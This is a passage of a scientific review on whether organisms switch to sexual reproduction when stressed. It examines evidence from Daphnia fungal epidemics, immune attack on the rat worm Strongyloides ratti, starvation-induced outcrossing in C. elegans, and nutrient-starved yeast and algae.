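Hite and colleagues sampled 32 lakes in southwestern Indiana between 2009 and 2015, some for one year and others for up to seven. They visited every week or two from mid-August to early December and examined about 400 *Daphnia* each time. To measure the size of an epidemic, they added up the share of infected animals over the season, so 10% infected for 30 days counts the same as 30% infected for 10 days. They measured sex as the highest proportion of males among the adults during the season.

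Lakes with larger epidemics had more males. The correlation was 0.43, so epidemic size accounts for about 18% of the variation in male frequency between lakes. Lakes with more males also had more females carrying resting eggs, with a correlation of 0.55.

In 2011, males appeared slightly earlier and became more common in Midland Lake, which had a large epidemic, than in Dogwood Lake, which had a small one. Females with resting eggs appeared in Midland in late October, but Hite and colleagues found none in Dogwood before they stopped sampling.

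The epidemics and sex both peak in autumn, but the shared timing doesn't explain why some lakes have more of both than others. Crowding might, because it triggers sex and can also help a parasite spread.

### Adding the fungus to enclosures

To test whether the fungus was the cause, Hite and colleagues hung 28 enclosures, each six metres deep and one metre wide, from rafts in a lake in Bloomington, Indiana. In September 2011 they stocked the enclosures with *Daphnia* from the lake. They added nutrients to half the enclosures, and fungal spores to half of those with added nutrients and half of those without. They then counted the animals twice a week for 40 days, or about seven generations.

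Males first appeared around 5 October in enclosures with and without the fungus. Where no nutrients were added, males peaked at about 42% of adults in enclosures without the fungus and about 66% in enclosures with it. Where nutrients were added, the peak was about 52% in enclosures without the fungus and higher in enclosures with it. The difference between infected and uninfected enclosures was statistically significant (P = 0.005), but nutrients had no detectable effect on how common males became.

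The enclosures with the fungus were less crowded on average because disease reduced the number of *Daphnia*. Crowding therefore can't explain their extra males, since it would have led to more males in the enclosures without the fungus.

The fungus seems to strengthen the response to autumn without replacing autumn as the trigger. Gutierrez, Bernal and Searle (2025), in *Impacts of Selective Predation on Infection Prevalence and Host Susceptibility*, kept 30 populations of *D. dentifera* with the same fungus for ten weeks, at 20°C with 16 hours of light a day and regular food. Of the 19,234 animals they counted, only 104 (about 0.5%) were male. Every population received the fungus, so the experiment can't show whether the fungus slightly increased the number of males. But an epidemic in summer conditions did not cause anything like the switch that Hite and colleagues saw in October.

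The fungus could also have caused the enclosure result by changing which clones were present. The animals came from a lake, so they probably belonged to many clones, and *D. dentifera* can evolve considerably during a single epidemic. If the more resistant clones also happened to have more sons, males would become more common even if no mother changed her behaviour. At Leitholm, the susceptible *Daphnia magna* clones had more sex, but this may not hold for another species and parasite.

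### Smaller clutches with more sons

Hite and colleagues avoided this problem in the laboratory by using a single clone. They set up six crowded flasks at 15°C with eight hours of light a day, to imitate the end of the season, and added the fungus to three of them. After 18 days they took 15 adult females from each flask, put each in her own tube, and determined the sex of her young for up to three clutches.

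All the females from the flasks with the fungus were infected. They had smaller clutches than the healthy females (P = 0.018), and a larger share of their young were male (P = 0.019). Other clones may respond less, because this one readily reproduces sexually.

A larger share of sons doesn't necessarily mean more sons. If a healthy mother has two sons in a clutch of ten and an infected one has two in a clutch of six, the share rises from 20% to 33% only because the infected mother has fewer daughters. This would still be a shift towards sex, because she would be putting a larger share of her remaining reproduction into males.

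The experiment also doesn't show whether the mothers were responding to their own infection or to their neighbours'. To maintain the signals that trigger male production, Hite and colleagues added water from each female's original flask to her tube, so infected mothers got water from infected crowds and healthy mothers from healthy ones. Signals from infected neighbours could have contributed to the response, as they may have in two of the Leitholm clones.

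### Do males simply survive better?

Males could become more common during an epidemic even if mothers never changed the sex of their offspring, because the fungus might kill mainly females. For this alone to raise the male share of adults from 42% to 66%, the fungus would have to kill almost two-thirds of the adult females and none of the males.

Hite and colleagues modeled this possibility mathematically. If males were completely immune, larger epidemics would almost certainly leave a higher proportion of males. Partial resistance could have the same effect, as long as infection did not kill males too quickly.

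Their field data at first seemed to support this explanation, but infection rates in a lake depend on more than resistance. In both the lakes and the enclosures, a smaller share of males than of adult females was infected. Males are smaller, and smaller *Daphnia* filter less water and so swallow fewer spores. But males also appear late in the season, so many of them may be too young to show an infection, which takes nine or ten days to become visible.

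Hite and colleagues therefore measured resistance directly. They put single animals in small tubes with algae and spores for two days, used the remaining algae to calculate how much water each had filtered, and checked for infection 19 days later. Then they fitted a model in which the risk of infection is the number of spores swallowed multiplied by the chance that each one causes an infection. They assumed that filtering increases with the square of body length, so the table gives filtering rates per square millimetre.

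| Estimate | Males | Juvenile females | Adult females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water filtered per day, allowing for size | 2.65 ml | 4.83 ml | 5.71 ml |
| Infections per 10,000 spores swallowed | 6.4 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Risk of infection, allowing for size (males = 1) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Males filtered less than half as much water as adult females of the same size would have, but each spore they swallowed seemed about twice as likely to infect them, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Adult females are also larger, which should have put them at greater risk, but they fed less when there were many spores. Males and females did not differ significantly in how often they became infected, so Hite and colleagues rejected the idea that males are more resistant.

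This result is less decisive than it looks, because the tubes had 150 or 350 spores per millilitre, whereas Hite and colleagues started the enclosure epidemics with only 3.6. In their model, so few spores would hardly reduce feeding, so larger females would be at greater risk than males. For example, a female 1.3 times as long as a male would have nearly twice his risk of infection. The estimates are also imprecise, because there were only 15 animals of each kind at each dose. Better male survival may therefore have contributed to the extra males in the lakes and enclosures.

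Differences in survival can't explain the results from the single clone, because Hite and colleagues determined the sex of the young within about two days of birth, before the fungus could have killed many of them. Most likely, infected mothers have a larger share of sons, and differences in survival may add to the effect outdoors.

Differences in survival between the sexes could matter more with other parasites. According to *Is there a sicker sex?*, male *Daphnia magna* are more resistant to *Pasteuria* than females, and infection shortens males' lives less. Counting males during a *Pasteuria* epidemic would therefore be an unreliable way to tell whether mothers were investing more in sex.

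### Sons without resting eggs

Sex requires resting eggs as well as males, but no resting eggs appeared in the enclosures or the laboratory. Hite and colleagues think the enclosure experiment ended too early in the season. It ended around 23 October, and they first recorded females with resting eggs in Midland Lake on 26 October that year.

Male production is often a reasonable guide to how many resting eggs will follow. The two tended to go together in the Indiana lakes. Bruijning and colleagues also found that the *Daphnia magna* genotypes their model predicted would have the most sons at a given temperature made the most egg cases.

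Infection might affect the production of sons and resting eggs differently, because a resting egg takes more resources to make than a son. At Leitholm, two clones produced a larger share of sons in water from crowded, infected *Daphnia*, but this water did not increase resting egg production beyond the effect of crowding.

An epidemic could increase the proportion of sexual *Daphnia* while reducing the number of resting eggs a lake produces. Suppose a healthy population would have 1,000 females, 200 of them with resting eggs, and an epidemic leaves 400 females, 120 of them with resting eggs. The sexual proportion rises from 20% to 30%, but 80 fewer females carry resting eggs. This drop affects the next generation, even though the abandon-ship mechanism depends on which genotypes the 120 females have.

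### Fifteen lakes in Michigan

Gowler, Rogalski and colleagues (2021), in *Density, parasitism, and sexual reproduction are strongly correlated in lake Daphnia populations*, surveyed *Daphnia dentifera* in 15 lakes in southeastern Michigan from 2014 to 2016. They sampled about every two weeks from mid-July to mid-November and looked for nine parasites. They counted females with resting eggs and all males as sexual, and added up their share of the population over the season.

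Sexual reproduction began in late September at the earliest and generally increased through November. Some lakes had no sexual animals in some years, while others became almost entirely sexual. Lakes with a lot of sex in one year tended to have a lot in the others, so lasting differences between lakes, or between the clones that live in them, probably affect how much sex occurs.

*Daphnia* reproduced sexually more in lakes where they were more crowded, where more of them were infected, and where Gowler and colleagues found more parasite species. But crowded lakes also had more infection and more parasite species. The correlations that Gowler and colleagues published can be used to calculate how strongly sex would still be associated with infection and with the number of parasite species among equally crowded lakes.

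| Association with the amount of sex | Correlation | Correlation after accounting for crowding |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | 0.637 | |
| Number of parasite species | 0.602 | 0.21 |
| Share of animals infected | 0.350 | 0.17 |

Accounting for density removes most of the association between disease and sex, but after accounting for the share infected, the correlation between density and sex is still about 0.59. If crowding increased sex only by spreading disease, accounting for disease should have removed much more of this correlation. Some of it might remain even then, because infection is hard to measure accurately.

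Gowler and colleagues also compared statistical models with different combinations of these factors. A model with density alone predicted the amount of sex far better than one with the share infected alone, and adding the share infected did not improve the density model. A model with density and the number of parasite species did about as well as density alone.

The number of parasite species is especially hard to separate from density because the correlation between them was 0.791. A large population can support more kinds of parasite. Part of the association may also come from the sampling. Gowler and colleagues tried to examine at least 200 animals, but some samples contained fewer, and a smaller sample is less likely to include a rare parasite.

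The direction of cause and effect is uncertain in these data. Crowding triggers sex, but sex then reduces crowding because resting eggs lie dormant instead of adding to the swimming population. A parasite that kills its hosts also reduces crowding. For these reasons, and because nobody knows how long *Daphnia* take to respond to disease, Gowler and colleagues compared totals for whole seasons instead of trying to work out what happened first.

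An earlier lake study has a similar limitation. According to Gowler and colleagues, *Long-term disease dynamics in lakes* (Johnson, Ives and colleagues, 2009) found more sexual reproduction in *Daphnia* in years with more infection by a chytrid, another kind of fungus. Comparing years reduces the problem of lasting differences between lakes, but a good year for *Daphnia* could increase both crowding and disease.

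### Why the two surveys disagree

The fungus that Hite and colleagues studied had almost no association with sex in the Michigan lakes.

| Parasite | Average share infected | Highest share infected | Correlation with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blastulidium*, which attacks embryos | 2.2% | 11.2% | 0.369 |
| *Spirobacillus*, a bacterium that sterilises its host | 1.7% | 20.1% | 0.256 |
| Two gut parasites, counted together | 13.5% | 57.8% | 0.231 |
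| *Pasteuria* | 4.9% | 36.5% | 0.218 |
| *Metschnikowia* | 0.9% | 14.0% | 0.018 |

Only the correlation for *Blastulidium* was statistically significant, and with five comparisons one such result could easily be chance.

The simplest explanation for the disagreement about *Metschnikowia* is that the parasite was rare in Michigan. More than half of the samples had none, and on average only 0.9% of animals were infected. Even if every infected animal became sexual, the sexual share of the population would rise by less than one percentage point, which would be undetectable among lakes where that share ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

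The two correlations, 0.43 and 0.018, may also differ less than they seem to. If the true correlation were the same in both states, surveys of this size would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15. That calculation treats each year's observation of a Michigan lake as independent, but lakes were similar from one year to the next, so the evidence for a real difference is even weaker.

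Crowding may also have inflated the correlation in Indiana. Hite and colleagues checked for crowding in the enclosures but did not adjust the lake survey for it. If larger epidemics occurred in more crowded lakes, as in Michigan, crowding could account for part of the 0.43 correlation. The enclosure results show that the fungus can increase the proportion of males, but not how much of the difference between lakes it causes.

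Parasites also differ in how much they harm their hosts. In Michigan the gut parasites were more common than the other four parasites combined, and one of the gut parasites had no detectable effect on its host's lifespan. If *Daphnia* have sex because they are in poor condition, a parasite that does little harm should have little effect on how often they have sex. Counting all infections together would then hide the effect of the harmful ones.

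The surveys are compatible if crowding and season determine most of the variation in sexual reproduction, and infection with a harmful parasite adds to it. The Michigan results count against the stronger claim that disease is the main reason some lake populations reproduce sexually more than others.

### Separating crowding from disease

Gowler and colleagues suggest that future surveys also measure predators and food, using the clutch sizes of uninfected females to estimate how well fed the animals are. These measurements would help, but surveys alone probably can't separate factors that so often occur together.

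A better experiment would repeat the enclosure study while controlling density. Researchers could regularly remove animals from some enclosures and let others become crowded, with and without the fungus in each group, and continue into December to count the resting eggs. Identifying the clones at the start and end would show whether mothers had changed how many sons they produced or the fungus had left behind clones that have more sons.

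A laboratory experiment with several clones under autumn conditions would be needed to find out what the mothers respond to. Infected and healthy sisters would be kept in water from either infected or healthy crowds, to separate the effect of a mother's own infection from that of her neighbours'. A third group of healthy sisters would get just enough food to produce clutches as small as those of the infected females. If these underfed sisters produced as many sons and resting eggs as the infected ones, *Daphnia* would probably be responding to poor condition in general. If the infected sisters produced more, they would be responding to something specific to the disease.

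## Parasitic and free-living nematodes under immune attack and stress

The parasite *Strongyloides ratti*, a small worm that lives in the gut of rats, turns to sex when its host's immune system attacks it. Experiments on a single clonal line show this effect clearly. It is less certain that sex helps the worms withstand the attack, because the host's immune responses to other things also seem to trigger sex, and wild worms in Britain hardly ever seem to have sex. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm that lives in rotting fruit and plant stems, mates more with males after going hungry, but its alternative to mating is fertilising itself rather than cloning.

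### Two routes to the next rat

The adult worms in a rat's gut are all female, and they clone themselves. Their eggs leave in the rat's faeces, where the larvae can develop in two ways. A larva on the direct route moults twice and becomes an infective larva, which burrows through a rat's skin, travels to the gut and grows into another cloning female. A larva on the sexual route moults four times and becomes a free-living male or female. These adults mate outside the rat, and all their offspring become infective larvae.

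Both routes therefore end in the same hardy stage, the infective larva. These larvae crawl away from the faeces and can survive for months without feeding, while the sexual adults stay close to the faeces and live for a week at most in the laboratory. A water flea may need sex to produce offspring that survive the winter, but a clonal *Strongyloides* larva is as durable as one with two parents. If attack makes these worms have more sex, the need for a dormant stage can't be the reason.

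### Raising and suppressing the rats' immunity

Rats become resistant to worms that have infected them. Gemmill, Viney and Read (1997), in *Host immune status determines sexuality in a parasitic nematode*, reasoned that if this resistance works best against the genotypes that provoked it, a worm's clonal offspring will struggle to reinfect the same rat, while offspring with new gene combinations may do better. This is a version of the Red Queen hypothesis in which a single rat's immune memory replaces an evolving enemy. It predicts that more larvae should take the sexual route when the rat is immune.

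Gemmill, Viney and Read infected rats with worms that all descended from one cloning female, so inherited differences between worms couldn't explain the results. They cultured the rats' faeces for three days at a time and counted how many larvae had become sexual adults. They altered or compared the rats' immunity in four ways.

| Difference in immunity | Rats compared | Share of larvae that became sexual adults |
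|---|---|---|
| Daily steroid injections from day 18 of the infection, which suppress immunity | 3 treated, 3 untreated | Had been rising in both groups, but fell in the treated rats |
| Radiation three days before infection, which kills immune cells | 3 treated, 3 untreated | Rose more slowly in the treated rats |
| An inherited lack of a working thymus, which T cells need to mature | 4 without, 4 with | Rose much more slowly in rats without one |
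| An earlier infection with 1 to 50 larvae, which researchers then cleared with a drug | 8 with, 3 without | Higher in previously infected rats |

In nearly all the samples used for the statistical tests, between 20% and 80% of the larvae had become sexual adults. The treatments also strongly affected the infections. The four rats without a thymus shed about 3.2 million larvae each, compared with 240,000 from ordinary rats, and all four were still infected when the experiment ended after 324 days.

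Any one of these methods might have affected the worms in some way other than through immunity. A steroid, for example, could act on a worm directly. But the radiation was given before infection, and the rats without a thymus received neither steroids nor radiation. Four different side effects are unlikely to have all changed the amount of sex in the direction expected from immunity.

Crowding was a more serious problem, because a rat with weak immunity sheds more larvae, and crowding in the faeces can also influence how they develop. Gemmill, Viney and Read therefore infected some rats with 100 larvae and others with 500, and gave steroids to half of each group. Between days 13 and 17, untreated rats given 500 larvae shed about as many as treated rats given 100. Although crowding was similar, a smaller share of the larvae from the treated rats became sexual. A similar comparison using radiation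 gave the same result. The groups had only three rats each, but the effect of the steroid was statistically significant (P < 0.01).

This is close to an ideal test of whether attack makes a clone switch to sex. No study of resting eggs in *Daphnia* has produced as clear a result.

### Two switches

According to *The control of morph development in the parasitic nematode Strongyloides ratti* (Harvey, Gemmill and colleagues, 2000), the share of sexual adults depends on two separate switches. The first determines whether a larva is male or female, and the rat's immunity affects it. The second determines whether a female becomes an infective larva or a free-living adult, and both the rat's immunity and the temperature outside the rat affect it.

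In *Strongyloides*, females have two X chromosomes and males have one. A cloning mother can therefore have a son by leaving an X chromosome out of the egg. In *Sex determination in Strongyloides ratti* (Harvey, 1999), host immunity increased the proportion of sons. It also increased the proportion of daughters that became free-living adults, apparently by making them more sensitive to temperature.

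Together, the two effects increase the number of sexual larvae. If 20 of every 100 larvae are male and a quarter of the 80 females become free-living adults, 40 larvae are sexual, because all the males are free-living. If immunity raises the number of males to 30 and the free-living share of the females to a half, 65 are sexual.

Older mothers also had more sons, but their daughters were no more likely to become free-living. The extra sons may partly explain why the sexual share rose slowly even in rats with damaged immune systems.

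It makes sense that temperature matters, because a free-living adult has to feed, grow and find a mate in rat droppings, whereas an infective larva only has to wait for a rat. Gemmill, Viney and Read note that earlier research on the genus had found more sex when conditions were good outside the host and bad inside it.

### Does any immune response have this effect?

Worms could be having more sex in immune rats to evade immunity, but they could also be responding to stress of any kind. One theory is that sex helps under general stress because it produces offspring with different numbers of harmful mutations. Suppose worms can tolerate 12 such mutations in a susceptible rat but only 8 in an immune one. A worm with 10 will have clonal offspring with 10, none of which will survive in the immune rat. If it mates, its offspring may have anywhere from 6 to 14, so some will survive. Sex would then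 be useful whatever the immune response was directed against.

Gemmill (1999), in *Experimental and comparative analyses of the evolutionary ecology of parasitic nematodes*, tested this by immunising rats in groups of five. One group was first given a small *S. ratti* infection, two groups were infected with another gut worm, *Nippostrongylus brasiliensis*, two were injected with sheep red blood cells, and one was not immunised. All the rats then received 500 *S. ratti* larvae.

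Immunity to the other worm reduced the number of *S. ratti* larvae about as much as immunity to *S. ratti* itself, but only immunity to *S. ratti* increased the share of larvae that became sexual. Gemmill took this as support for the Red Queen hypothesis, but acknowledged that the other worm might not have caused enough stress.

West, Gemmill and colleagues (2001), in *Immune stress and facultative sex in a parasitic nematode*, reached the opposite conclusion, that stress favours sex and that their results do not support the immune evasion hypothesis. They again used *Nippostrongylus* and sheep red blood cells, and added *Strongyloides venezuelensis*, a close relative of *S. ratti*. Immune responses to these other sources also increased the amount of sex.

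The later conclusion probably deserves more weight, since Gemmill was an author of both studies and an experiment with five rats per group could easily miss a moderate effect. The sheep red blood cells are the most informative case, because immunity to another worm might also partly recognise *S. ratti*, while immunity to sheep's blood is unlikely to do so.

However, "stress" may not be quite the right word. In Gemmill's experiment, the red blood cells did not reduce the number of larvae the worms produced. If that was also true in the later experiment, the larvae were responding to some sign of an active immune system rather than to harm.

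West and colleagues' result also concerns what triggers sex rather than what function it serves. If the immunity worms meet in wild rats is usually directed against their own species, a worm that responds to any immune activity will usually respond at the right time. Sex could then still be a way to evade immunity, even though sheep's blood can trigger it in a laboratory.

There is some evidence for the kind of immunity that evasion requires. Gemmill, Viney and Read cite experiments from 1986 in which rats were better protected against the inbred line of *S. ratti* that had infected them before than against other lines. *Strongyloides ratti and S. venezuelensis*, a review of the two species, adds that clonal lines differ in how well they survive and reproduce as immunity develops, and the abandon-ship mechanism also requires such differences.

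The best test would compare sexual and clonal larvae from the same parents in rats that are immune to those parents, much as Auld and colleagues did with *Daphnia* and the next year's bacteria. The parents of the sexual larvae would have to come from different clones, because mating between the sons and daughters of one cloning female is much like self-fertilisation and brings in no new genes.

### More larvae, a week later

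Another possible advantage of the sexual route is that it multiplies the larvae. Suppose two larvae can either become two infective larvae straight away or mature, mate and produce 20 infective larvae a week later. If each infective larva has a 1% chance of settling in a rat, the direct route yields 0.02 new parasites on average and the sexual route 0.2.

This doesn't yet explain why immunity should matter. If the rats become immune and the chance falls to 0.1%, both numbers fall to a tenth, and the sexual route is still ten times better. Immunity has to change something else, most likely how much a larva loses by the delay. A worm in a susceptible rat begins to shed eggs after four or five days and then produces more than 50 a day, so a larva that gets in a week early can have shed at least 100 eggs by the time its rival's offspring arrive. In an immune rat it would shed far fewer, so it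 loses less by waiting.

On this view, worms should infect rats directly while rats are easy to infect, and breed outside the host once infection becomes harder. Gemmill, Viney and Read point out that this explains why there is a free-living generation, but not why that generation reproduces sexually. *S. ratti* females can evidently clone themselves, and free-living females that did so would leave more daughters because they would not have to produce sons.

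The disadvantage of sex would be smaller if free-living worms mostly mated with their siblings. In theory, mothers should then produce many more daughters than sons, since a few sons can fertilise all their sisters, but Gemmill, Viney and Read did not consistently find this excess of daughters. Alternatively, the species may have inherited the link between living outside a rat and having sex, and never evolved a way to break it. Worms could then benefit from breeding outside an immune rat even if mixing their genes gave them no advantage.

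### Clones in British rats

Sex appears to be rare in *S. ratti* from wild rats, which is not what we would expect if the worm depended on sex to get past immunity. Cole, Holroyd and colleagues (2023), in *The parasitic nematode Strongyloides ratti exists predominantly as populations of long-lived asexual lineages*, collected 308 droppings from three sites around the Bristol Channel and found the worm in 114 of them. They cultured the droppings and isolated 10,471 infective larvae, but saw no sexual adults.

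The worms' DNA suggests that mating had been rare for much longer than one season. Cole and colleagues sequenced 90 larvae, which fell into five groups of related clones. The three main groups occurred at all three sites, sometimes in the same rat, yet they showed little sign of having exchanged genes. The researchers estimate that the last common ancestor of one group lived about 9,000 years ago, and that two of the groups separated about 161,000 years ago.

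These dates assume two generations a year. The true number could be higher, since a worm can start laying eggs within a week of infecting a rat, and the lineages would then be younger. At ten generations a year, the 9,000 years would shrink to about 1,800, but that would still be about 18,000 generations with little or no sex, in hosts that acquire immunity.

British worms can evidently persist without using sex to evade immunity. The genes they rely on inside the rat have about four times as many variable sites as the genome as a whole. Cole and colleagues suggest that each lineage may have built up a set of gene variants that works against many kinds of rat.

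The laboratory results may therefore be a poor guide to what most wild worms do. Cole and colleagues suspect that years of breeding have accidentally selected for more sex in the standard laboratory line. The line in the immunity experiments came from North America, and sex may also be more common in Japan. Gemmill, Viney and Read had already mentioned that some wild-caught lines never produce sexual adults in the laboratory.

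### Why selfing is not cloning

*C. elegans* has two sexes, hermaphrodites and males. A hermaphrodite makes sperm while young and then switches to making eggs, which it can fertilise with its own sperm (selfing). It can also mate with another individual (outcrossing), but only with a male.

Selfing is a form of sexual reproduction, because the parent shuffles its two sets of genes and puts one set into each egg and sperm. If a worm has one copy of gene version A and one of version a, a quarter of its selfed offspring have two copies of A, a quarter have two copies of a, and half have one of each, like the parent. If the worm could clone itself, all its offspring would have one of each.

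However, each generation of selfing leaves less genetic variation to reshuffle. The number of genes for which a worm has two different versions halves every generation, on average. If a worm starts with 1,000 such genes, a descendant ten generations later will have about one. From then on, selfed offspring are almost identical to their parent and to each other, and only mating with a male from another lineage can produce new combinations.

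Cloning preserves pairs of different versions of a DNA site, and new mutations add more. At 84% of the variable sites in the British *Strongyloides*, more worms than expected had two different versions. Long-term selfing would have made such worms rarer than expected.

When *C. elegans* turns to males, it switches from one form of sex, selfing, to another, outcrossing. The theory of conditional sex still applies in part, because a gene in a long-selfed lineage is inherited with the same set of other genes, as it would be in a clone. Outcrossing also has a similar disadvantage to sex in a clonal species, because half of all outcrossed offspring are male, while nearly all selfed offspring are hermaphrodites that can reproduce alone.

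This difference in sex ratio makes outcrossing easy to measure. The share of offspring that came from mating is about twice the share that are male. For example, if 20% are male, about 40% came from mating. The estimate needs a small correction for males that arise without mating, when an egg or sperm lacks an X chromosome.

### Starved worms and their mates

When young *C. elegans* larvae are starved or crowded, they can turn into dauer larvae, a tough stage that doesn't feed and can travel to new food. Once they find food, they grow up and reproduce. The dauer stage therefore comes before mating, whereas a water flea's resting egg is produced by mating.

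In *Sexual Partners for the Stressed* (2009), Morran, Cappy and colleagues starved worms until they became dauer larvae, then let them mature. The proportion of males rose in strains from Hawaii and France, but not in N2, the standard laboratory strain, which came from Britain. The most responsive strain changed from mostly selfing to almost entirely outcrossing, which implies that nearly half its offspring were male.

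Part of the increase arose because males and hermaphrodites did not survive the dauer stage equally well. Hite and colleagues faced the same difficulty with male *Daphnia* during epidemics. But Morran and colleagues also found more outcrossing after the dauer stage, so survival doesn't fully explain the increase.

Slowinski, Gresham and colleagues (2024), in *Outcrossing in Caenorhabditis elegans increases in response to food limitation*, excluded both the dauer stage and the difference in survival as factors. They fed worms well until the last larval stage, when it is too late to become a dauer, and then put each hermaphrodite on a plate with one male for 48 hours. Some plates had plenty of bacteria to eat, while others got a bacterial culture diluted ten million times.

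The hungry pairs outcrossed more, both in an inbred Hawaiian strain (P = 0.028) and in a more varied population derived from it (P = 0.003). Hunger did not increase the number of males that hermaphrodites produced on their own, so the extra males must have come from mating. Other stresses can produce males without mating. *Mitonuclear Mismatch is Associated With Increased Male Frequency, Outcrossing, and Male Sperm Size in Experimentally-Evolved C. elegans* notes that heat and alcohol can do so by causing errors in chromosome segregation. *Male frequency in Caenorhabditis elegans increases in response to chronic irradiation* reports more males at higher doses of gamma radiation, but a count of males alone can't show that stressed worms are choosing to mate.

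Slowinski and colleagues suggest that outcrossing might help a hungry worm because, when food runs out, its offspring will probably have to settle somewhere different, where varied offspring may do better than copies. Hunger would then be a cue that the environment is about to change. They also suggest that, because hungry worms roam more, a hermaphrodite and a male on the same plate may simply meet more often. Filming the pairs could separate these explanations by showing whether hungry worms meet more often or are more likely to mate when they do.

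The most recent experiments suggest that males are responsible for much of the effect. In *Mating strategies in Caenorhabditis elegans populations are determined by male developmental history*, Al-Saadi, Luo and colleagues (2026) put equal numbers of N2 hermaphrodites and males together, in all four combinations of parents that had and had not been through the dauer stage. They found that outcrossing increased after dauer.

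The increase depended mainly on whether the males had been dauer larvae. Former dauer males were better at finding mates by scent. N2 may not have responded in the earlier study because only about two in every thousand N2 worms are normally male, so better mate-finding by males would make little difference.

This result makes stress-induced outcrossing look less like the conditional sex in the models. A male can't reproduce without mating, so a male that gets better at mating isn't switching between ways of reproducing. Only the hermaphrodite can self-fertilize instead, and its history had less influence. A gene that makes starved males search harder for mates could spread just because those males father more young, even if genetic variation doesn't benefit the young.

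Outcrossing is also rare in wild *C. elegans*, although the worms probably often go hungry. Slowinski and colleagues point out that a few individuals usually start each new colony, and if none is male, the colony cannot outcross. Outcrossed offspring may also be no better off. *On the potential for extinction by Muller's Ratchet in Caenorhabditis elegans* cites evidence that wild worms of mixed ancestry do worse than others, perhaps because outcrossing breaks up combinations of genes that work well together.

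In laboratory experiments described in *Selective pressures that drive the evolution and maintenance of outcrossing*, populations that outcrossed adapted faster to a harmful bacterium. This benefit arises over many generations, so it doesn't show that a sick worm mates more than a healthy one. Slowinski and colleagues list parasites among the stressors that researchers still need to test. Such a test should pair infected and uninfected hermaphrodites of one strain with healthy, well-fed males, so that any difference in outcrossing must come from the hermaphrodites.

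## Starved yeasts, fungi and algae, and bacteria exposed to antibiotics

Much of the evidence that organisms in poor condition have more sex comes from microbes and fungi, as Ram and Hadany's review, *Condition-dependent sex*, found. But in many of these species sex also produces a tough spore, and some biologists think sex repairs damaged DNA. Evidence from the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* comes closest to showing that stressed organisms benefit from having varied offspring. Some bacteria respond to antibiotics by taking up DNA from other cells, which resembles sex in some ways, but the best-supported immediate benefit is that they survive damage better.

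### How a starving yeast cell makes spores

A diploid cell of baker's yeast usually enters meiosis only when it has run out of nitrogen and glucose but still has a poorer source of carbon, such as acetate. *When growth becomes risky*, the 2026 review of fungi, explains the combination. Without nitrogen there is little point in dividing further, glucose blocks the genes for meiosis, and acetate provides the energy to finish the spores. The process then goes as follows:

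1. While food is plentiful, two signalling systems called PKA and TOR promote growth and keep the genes for meiosis inactive.
2. When nitrogen and glucose run out, both systems quieten down, and a gene called *IME1* becomes active.
3. *IME1* turns on the other genes that meiosis requires.
4. The cell copies its chromosomes, shuffles them and divides them twice, which leaves four haploid nuclei.
5. A protective wall forms around each nucleus, so the old cell now contains four spores.
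6. When food returns, the spores germinate, and haploid cells of opposite mating types fuse into diploid ones.

Starving yeast cells reliably form tough spores, which mate after the famine ends. Spores often mate with others from the same cell, which can only reshuffle the genes that cell already had. Wild baker's yeast probably mates with unrelated yeast only about once in 10,000 generations, so starvation seldom leads to much new genetic variety.

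Meiosis takes energy and raw materials, so a cell that has run out of both can't complete it. The most starved cells may therefore have less sex than less starved ones, contrary to the simplest version of fitness-associated sex.

Experiments that starve yeast can't show whether the benefit of sex is toughness, variety or repair, because yeast cells can make spores only through meiosis. Experimenters can get around this by controlling when the yeast has sex. Harvard Gazette's *The why behind sex* (2026) describes such an experiment from Michael Desai's laboratory, which started with a dozen identical yeast populations and made some of them have sex for one generation in every hundred. After 960 generations in a constant, favourable environment, the sexual populations were 8% fitter than their ancestor and the asexual ones 5.7% fitter. In saltier, hotter, less acidic or phosphate-poor conditions,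 the sexual populations had an advantage of 2 to 5.6%.

Desai's explanation is that an asexual lineage can't separate a helpful mutation from harmful ones in the same cell, some of which do little damage until the environment changes. Sex lets the helpful mutation spread without them. Tough spores are an unlikely explanation for the advantage, because the researchers measured how well the populations did afterwards rather than how many cells survived starvation.

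The experiment doesn't show that yeast should have sex when stressed, though, because the researchers chose when the yeast had sex. It also leaves out most of the disadvantage of sex. If meiosis takes two days, a well-fed rival that divides every 90 minutes gains 32 extra divisions, and a sexual lineage with a 5% advantage would need several hundred generations to catch up. A starving yeast cell gives up much less growth, as Kleiman and Tannenbaum also argue.

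Two yeast experiments seemed to conflict over how sex is beneficial. One, from 1997, concluded that sex clears out harmful mutations, and the other, from 2005, that it speeds up adaptation to a new environment. In *A Dual Role for Sex?*, Gorodetsky and Tannenbaum (2008) argue that both are right. They modelled cells with two chromosomes, each of which works only if its sequence exactly matches an ideal one. In a constant environment, the sexual population ended up fitter because it had fewer defective chromosomes. When the ideal sequence changed at regular intervals, the sexual population also adapted faster and could keep up with changes that were too rapid for the asexual one. Their comparison assumes that finding a mate takes almost no time, so it shows that sex can provide both benefits but doesn't test whether either would outweigh the time spent on a longer search.

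### Algae that mate when nitrogen runs out

*Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is a single-celled green alga that is haploid for most of its life. While it has nitrogen, it clones itself by dividing. When nitrogen runs out, cells of its two mating types, called plus and minus, turn into gametes, the equivalents of eggs and sperm. A plus and a minus gamete stick together by their flagella, the whip-like threads they swim with, and then fuse. The resulting diploid cell grows a thick wall and becomes dormant. If nitrogen returns before a gamete has found a partner, the gamete can go back to cloning itself.

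According to *Volvox and volvocine green algae*, nitrogen shortage triggers sex in most volvocine genera. The resulting dormant cells can survive for years frozen or dried, and they go through meiosis only after light and nutrients revive them. Starvation therefore triggers a different part of the sexual cycle in each of these organisms.

| Organism | Growing cells | What starvation triggers | When meiosis happens |
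|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | Often diploid | Meiosis | Before dormancy |
| Fission yeast | Haploid | Mating, then meiosis | Before dormancy |
| *Chlamydomonas* | Haploid | Mating | After dormancy |

In all three, sex leads to a stage that can survive starvation, which raises the same difficulty as the resting eggs of *Daphnia*. Starved *Chlamydomonas* cells would have good reason to mate even if every partner were genetically identical. The nitrogen experiments also starve the whole culture, so they can't test the abandon-ship mechanism.

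### Volvox and oxidative stress

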